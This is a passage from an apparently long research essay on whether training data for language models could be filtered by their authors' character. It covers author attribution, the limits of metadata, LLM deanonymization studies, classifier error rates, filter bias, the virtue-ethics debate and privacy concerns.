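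Masking individual tokens, so that the model doesn't learn from them, worked better than dropping whole lists. The trait seems to depend on a small share of the tokens, scattered over many lists, so averaging scores across a list hides most of the signal. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) also found that standard influence functions were bad at finding harmful training records, and switched to scoring tokens.

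A rival method usually beat all three at the token level. It compares teachers with different favourite animals and masks the tokens on which they would disagree. But there is no equivalent of those other teachers for a human author, because nobody can find out which words the swindler would have chosen if he had been honest.

### Grouping influence by author

Attribution may still be useful for choosing authors, even though dropping an author removes even more at once than dropping a list, because an author's average score could be reliable when the scores of single texts are not. Suppose dishonesty scores have a standard deviation of 1 among texts by the same person, and authors' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2. Authorship then accounts for about 4% of the variation between texts (0.04/1.04), so a single recipe's score is almost no guide to its author's influence. With 50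 texts per author, the noise in each average has a variance of 1/50, or 0.02, so about two-thirds of the variation between the averages reflects real differences between authors (0.04/0.06).

This can directly test whether an author's texts influence the model in similar ways. Researchers could score many texts on the same subjects by many people, then check whether two texts by one author have more similar scores than two texts by different authors. If not, knowing the author adds nothing to the text's own score. If so, the researchers could check whether the authors with high average scores are the ones whom independent raters judge dishonest. To confirm the result, they would retrain the model without one author's work and compare it with a model trained without an equal amount of similar text by other people.

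No published study appears to have measured how each author's work affects a model's values. The closest research measures influence by author to decide how much to pay people. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes dividing income among copyright owners with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. For each owner, the formula takes every possible combination of the other owners, measures how much the model improves when that owner's work is added to the training data, and averages the results. A researcher could use the same method to measure how much more honest the model becomes. An exact calculation for 20 authors would require training over a million models.

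*Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) calculates payments for 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works. The books include *Pride and Prejudice*, *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*. Each is by a different author, so an author's influence is the same as their book's. Attribution on such a collection could not separate the effect of Bram Stoker's character from the effect of his subject, vampires.

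Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, come closest to tracing an author's style. They trained a small model on books from the same library and had it continue a sentence by each author. To find the sources of a continuation, they adjusted the model to make that text more likely in one version and less likely in another, then looked for the training passages whose loss differed most between the two. For a sentence from a Civil War novel by Edward P. Roe, the top passage came from the same novel. Both the passage and the continuation were about a battle, so the match may reflect the subject as much as the writer.

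Berdoz and colleagues describe attribution to groups of texts as an open problem, because texts can have a joint effect that their separate scores don't show. This matters particularly for authors, because if a model infers a character from many texts together, a hundred letters by one swindler could change the model in a way that the sum of their small scores wouldn't show.

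## Can an author's character be judged across a whole corpus?

To filter training data by author, a developer has to identify who wrote each text, collect evidence about that person's character and set a threshold for dropping their work. To reject the swindler's soup recipe, the developer would have to trace a page about lentils to its author and find that person's record of fraud, then do the same kind of search for millions of other pages.

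### How much web text has a known author?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but several sources allow a rough estimate. Many web pages contain hidden markup that describes them to search engines. This markup usually follows a shared vocabulary called Schema.org, which has a field for the author. PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* reports that this field appears on more than 10 million domains. The figure comes from a dataset described in *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026). It counts domains, not pages, so a site with one signed article and a thousand unsigned pages presumably counts as much as a newspaper.

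Web Almanac's *Structured data*, a survey of web markup, counts pages. In the fastest-growing format, 1.40% of pages have markup for a blog post and 0.18% for an article. In an older format, 1.77% have markup for an article. Together these make up at most 3.35% of pages, since some may be counted twice. Some of these pages won't name an author, and many pages without the markup have a visible byline. Articles are also longer than most pages, so their share of the text is probably higher. Software could probably read an author's name from the markup on a few per cent of web pages.

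Visible bylines would add more, but existing software extracts them poorly. *Author Unknown* (Hatwar, Partridge and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods on 754 news articles in ten languages. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the extracted name matched the correct one, the best scores were 0.66 in Spanish, 0.48 in English and 0.15 in Hindi. This may be partly because articles often don't name an author. Annotators marked only 41 author credits in the 100 Hindi articles. Other articles credit a news agency or a username.

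Curated collections also have gaps in their author records. *SiDiaC-v.2.0* (2026), a corpus of Sinhala books, lists the author as unknown for 69 of its 185 titles. The open corpus described in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) has an optional author field.

A developer could judge whoever runs each website instead. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found 10.3 million websites with a page about their creators, and classified 7.7 million as belonging to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. It is unclear what an organisation's character would be, and swindlers are good at writing convincing self-descriptions.

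There are also many websites to judge. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl. Spending five minutes on each of the smaller domains would take about 600 years of full-time labour. A large company could afford that, but the sample is small by current standards. Checking only the larger domains would be quicker, but a newspaper or forum can have thousands of authors.

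Because so little text has a named author, the rule for anonymous text matters more than any other. If 3% of the sample has a usable name and a developer drops the rest, 6 billion tokens remain, about a fifth of what Wettig and colleagues used to train each of their one-billion-parameter models. If the developer keeps unsigned text, anyone can avoid the filter by leaving their name off.

### Recognising an author from the writing

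Language models can sometimes identify who wrote an unnamed text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and links. An AI agent with web access then correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. The process cost one to four dollars per person.

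These users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. The agent also had a summary of each person's posting history. In a separate test, the researchers matched people's comments in one Reddit film forum with their comments in others. At the same precision, they matched 48% of users who had mentioned at least ten films in both places, but only 3% of those with one film in common. A single recipe would usually contain too little information to match it with its author's other writing.

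Matching also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, they found 68% of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. They estimate they would find about 27% among 100 million.

Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested much shorter texts in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*. They gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper, along with five possible authors. Qwen 2.5 picked the right author 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Twenty researchers were right 11% of the time. Since that is worse than guessing, something about the lists of names may have misled them, and their result is a poor basis for judging the model.

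The model seems to have relied heavily on topic. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, its shortlist averaged 1.82 names and included the right one 84% of the time. When they came from a source with closely matched topics, the shortlist grew to 2.78 names and included the right one only 51% of the time. Random shortlists of the same average length, drawn from the five names, would include the right one slightly more often, 56% of the time. An author filter needs to tell apart people who write about the same things, such as a swindler and an honest cook who both post recipes.

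### Human or machine?

The author of a machine-written text could be the model, the person who prompted it or the company that trained it. A developer might want to treat such text separately, but models are bad at recognising it when asked. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, showed four commercial models a mixture of German chat messages written by students and by AI systems. No model identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages with any of the five prompts tested. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written those messages, recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own.

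The texts did contain the necessary clues, because simple classifiers separated the two kinds well, whether they used the internal activity of open models or just short sequences of words. Some commercial models' confidence ratings were also more useful than their verdicts. Using Opus 4.6's ratings to pick out the AI-written message from a pair with one of each kind would work 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt.

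Fine-tuning that included 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts improved the models' answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on the chat messages they tended to give the opposite of the correct answer. A classifier for honest authors could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar kind of text, and the developer would have no correct labels with which to detect the failure.

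### Identity, personality and virtue

Identifying an author, inferring their personality and judging whether they are good are separate tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. A guess about identity is either right or wrong, and a guess about personality can be compared with questionnaire results. Models inferred personality well in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, but from life stories that other models had written to fit personality profiles. Ordinary recipes and product reviews would reveal much less.

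Judgments of an author's character are hard to check because there is no accepted measure of virtue. A developer could train a classifier on writing by convicted fraudsters, but it might learn to recognise only the kind of fraudster who gets caught. Questionnaires don't help much, because a dishonest person can lie on them. There seems to be no published test of how well models infer honesty from writing on unrelated subjects.

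A developer who knows an author's name can at least look for outside evidence, such as court records and news reports, but most people who write online have left no such record.

### What a test that is 90% accurate would do

Suppose 5% of authors are malicious and a test correctly classifies 90% of malicious authors and 90% of the rest. For every 1,000 authors, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
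|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not malicious | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All authors | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The test flags 14% of authors, but only 32% of those it flags are malicious. The rest are innocent authors flagged by mistake, and they make up the majority because innocent authors far outnumber malicious ones.

Wrongly excluding 95 authors might be acceptable if the only concern is the model. The share of malicious authors falls from 5% to 0.6%, and a developer with text to spare can do without those 95. Excluding them is harder to defend to the authors themselves, especially if the list of excluded authors leaks.

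For 90% of the flagged authors to be malicious, the test could wrongly flag only five of the 950 non-malicious authors, or about 0.5%. A second test might also help. If it were as accurate as the original test and its mistakes were independent, about 50 authors would be flagged by both, and 81% of them would be malicious. But two language models may well make the same mistakes. When Gloire and Mitra combined two models' guesses about authors, the result was hardly better than the stronger model's alone.

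Joint authorship makes the problem worse. If a developer drops a text whenever the test flags any of its authors, a text by four unrelated people has a 45% chance of being dropped (1 − 0.86⁴), although 81% of such texts have no malicious author. If the developer drops a text only when the test flags most of its authors, a text by a swindler and three honest colleagues will usually be kept. Neither rule makes much sense for a Wikipedia article with hundreds of editors.

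### Whose writing gets lost

The calculation assumes that the test misjudges all authors equally often. Existing filters favour some groups of writers over others, and an author filter that relied on credentials or reputable publishers would probably do the same.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter used for GPT-3, which scores web text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. All the factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

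The filter also failed to identify honest writing. It gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. Scores depended far more on subject. Among student opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

Lucy and colleagues studied adults, using the jobs and places people mentioned on their websites. They tested ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English. When they used a filter like GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, home inspectors lost 33% of theirs. All five quality filters that used a trained model tended to give lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious jobs, though the relationship was weak. One of the language detectors was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. But pages by individuals generally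 did better than pages by organisations, which suggests that filters don't always favour professional writing.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) measured how often seven filters removed mentions of men and women from samples of Common Crawl. All five filters that used word lists or toxicity classifiers cut mentions of women the most, though usually by less than 1%. One word list had the largest effect, removing 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The two quality filters removed far more text and cut mentions of men more. One removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other filters had marked as harmful.

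These figures show that a filter can affect a group without anyone intending it. They count the people mentioned in a text, not its authors, so they don't show that women's own writing is removed more often. If a model takes on the values of the people who write its training text, a filter that keeps correspondents' writing more often than home inspectors' also changes whose values the model takes on.

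### Is there a stable character to judge?

Choosing authors by character assumes that people have one. Virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that begins with character, rests on the same assumption. Aristotle described a virtue as a settled disposition to feel and act well, for the right reasons.

In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), Linda Zagzebski argues that we start by pointing to people we admire on reflection and then study them to learn what makes them admirable, rather than starting with a list of virtues and looking for people who have them. Similarly, people could point to water before anyone knew it was H₂O. This view suits author selection well because, if she is right, nobody can list in advance everything a content filter should look for, and good people's writing might convey qualities that we haven't yet named.

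Admiration can be badly wrong, though. One of Zagzebski's examples was Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities for people with and without intellectual disabilities. In 2020, the year after his death, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had sexually abused at least six women. An author filter built in 2017 would almost certainly have kept his books about community and compassion. A supporter of the text-only view could reply that the books are still just as good to train on.

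Situationists doubt that most people have stable characters. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argued that broad traits such as honesty are much rarer than we suppose. Both drew on psychology experiments in which small changes in circumstances had large effects on behavior. In one, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. In an older study of schoolchildren by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, the average correlation between honesty in one kind of situation and honesty in another was only about 0.23.

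Doris does accept narrow traits. Someone may be reliably honest in examinations but not about money. On this view, a developer should judge the swindler's recipes separately from the letters to pensioners, which is close to judging by type of text.

Defenders of character reply that one act is a poor sample of a person. If honesty in any two situations has a correlation *r*, the averages over two sets of *n* situations should have a correlation of

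*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.23 and *n* = 20, this comes to 0.86. A long record can therefore show a stable difference between people even though any single act is weak evidence of one. A developer filtering by author would need many texts by each person, or other evidence of how the person behaves.

Virtue ethicists also point out that they never expected most people to be virtuous, so experiments on ordinary people cannot refute them. That may rescue the theory, but if real virtue is rare, a filter that keeps only virtuous authors will leave the developer with very little data.

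### Who counts as virtuous?

Even people who believe in character disagree about what good character is. Aristotle counted proper pride as a virtue, Christian writers praised humility, and David Hume dismissed humility as one of the "monkish virtues". Aristotle, who founded virtue ethics, also defended slavery, so a strict modern filter might exclude his work. Today, some people consider an employee who leaks documents about a company's misconduct brave, while others consider the employee disloyal.

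A developer can avoid much of this by excluding only people whom almost everyone would condemn, such as those who defraud pensioners. Identifying malice requires less agreement than identifying virtue. But this has a more limited effect, because a corpus without fraudsters is still mostly written by people with ordinary faults.

### Privacy and evasion

A filter that judges named people needs a file on each of them. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking information about authors on a large scale implies "a certain level of invasive surveillance". Hatwar and colleagues warn that someone who wanted to silence reporters sympathetic to transgender rights could search a corpus with authors' names attached to find those reporters and organise a harassment campaign against them. A score for moral character would make such files more damaging, and the people they describe might never learn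 of them or have a chance to correct them.

Identifying anonymous authors would be even worse. Some people write anonymously because they are swindlers, but others do so to report an abusive employer or describe an illness. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent's exact prompts and settings to prevent misuse.

People with something to hide can also disguise their writing style. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that attributes news articles to their authors partly by measuring style. They then used the agent's reasoning to guide rewrites that kept the meaning but made the author harder to identify. Both swindlers and journalists at risk could use this method.

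Swindlers can also get past an author filter by writing good text. The swindler might publish 99 honest recipes to earn a high score, then add one page recommending a fake investment. On the text-only view, the recipes are harmless and may even be useful, but a pure author filter would also accept the hundredth page because of the other 99. Language models make this strategy easier because they can write the recipes. An author score therefore can't replace a check on what each text says.

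### Alternatives to a ban

The mildest response to these objections is to give suspect authors less weight instead of removing them, for example with the weighting formula described earlier. In the example of 1,000 authors, if each flagged author's work counts for half, the innocent authors lose 5% of their total weight, compared with 10% under a ban. But the malicious authors' share falls only from 5% to 3%, while a ban would cut it to 0.6%. That may not be enough, since deleting half of the bad examples in Epifano's experiment with bad medical advice hardly reduced misalignment. Another option is to keep the texts and label them, although a wrong label would still attach a false judgement to someone's work.

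Judging texts by their implied author would avoid more of the problems. Such a classifier works on anonymous pages, creates no files on individuals, and doesn't depend on whether the real author is equally honest in other situations. If malicious writers were rare, most of its mistakes would still be about decent ones. It could also easily learn to prefer the subjects and dialect of admired authors, as GPT-3's filter did, and it would miss a well-concealed deception.

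The third possibility is to build a small corpus from people whom someone has checked, rather than judge the whole web. For fine-tuning, a developer could recruit 200 people, ask for their consent, pay them, check their references and have each write 25 answers, or 5,000 in total. Two days of checks per person would take one employee less than two years. The developer could deliberately include home inspectors and people from poor rural areas. The corpus for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, is a partial precedent. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe how its creators held events where communities of language researchers chose websites to include, though the researchers did not vet the sites' authors.

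A corpus of this size couldn't replace pretraining data. It also might not change a model's values much, since fine-tuning on human writing in the experiments described earlier often made models incoherent without reliably changing their values. But the corpus would suit a first comparison of authors judged more and less honest, because they could all answer the same questions.
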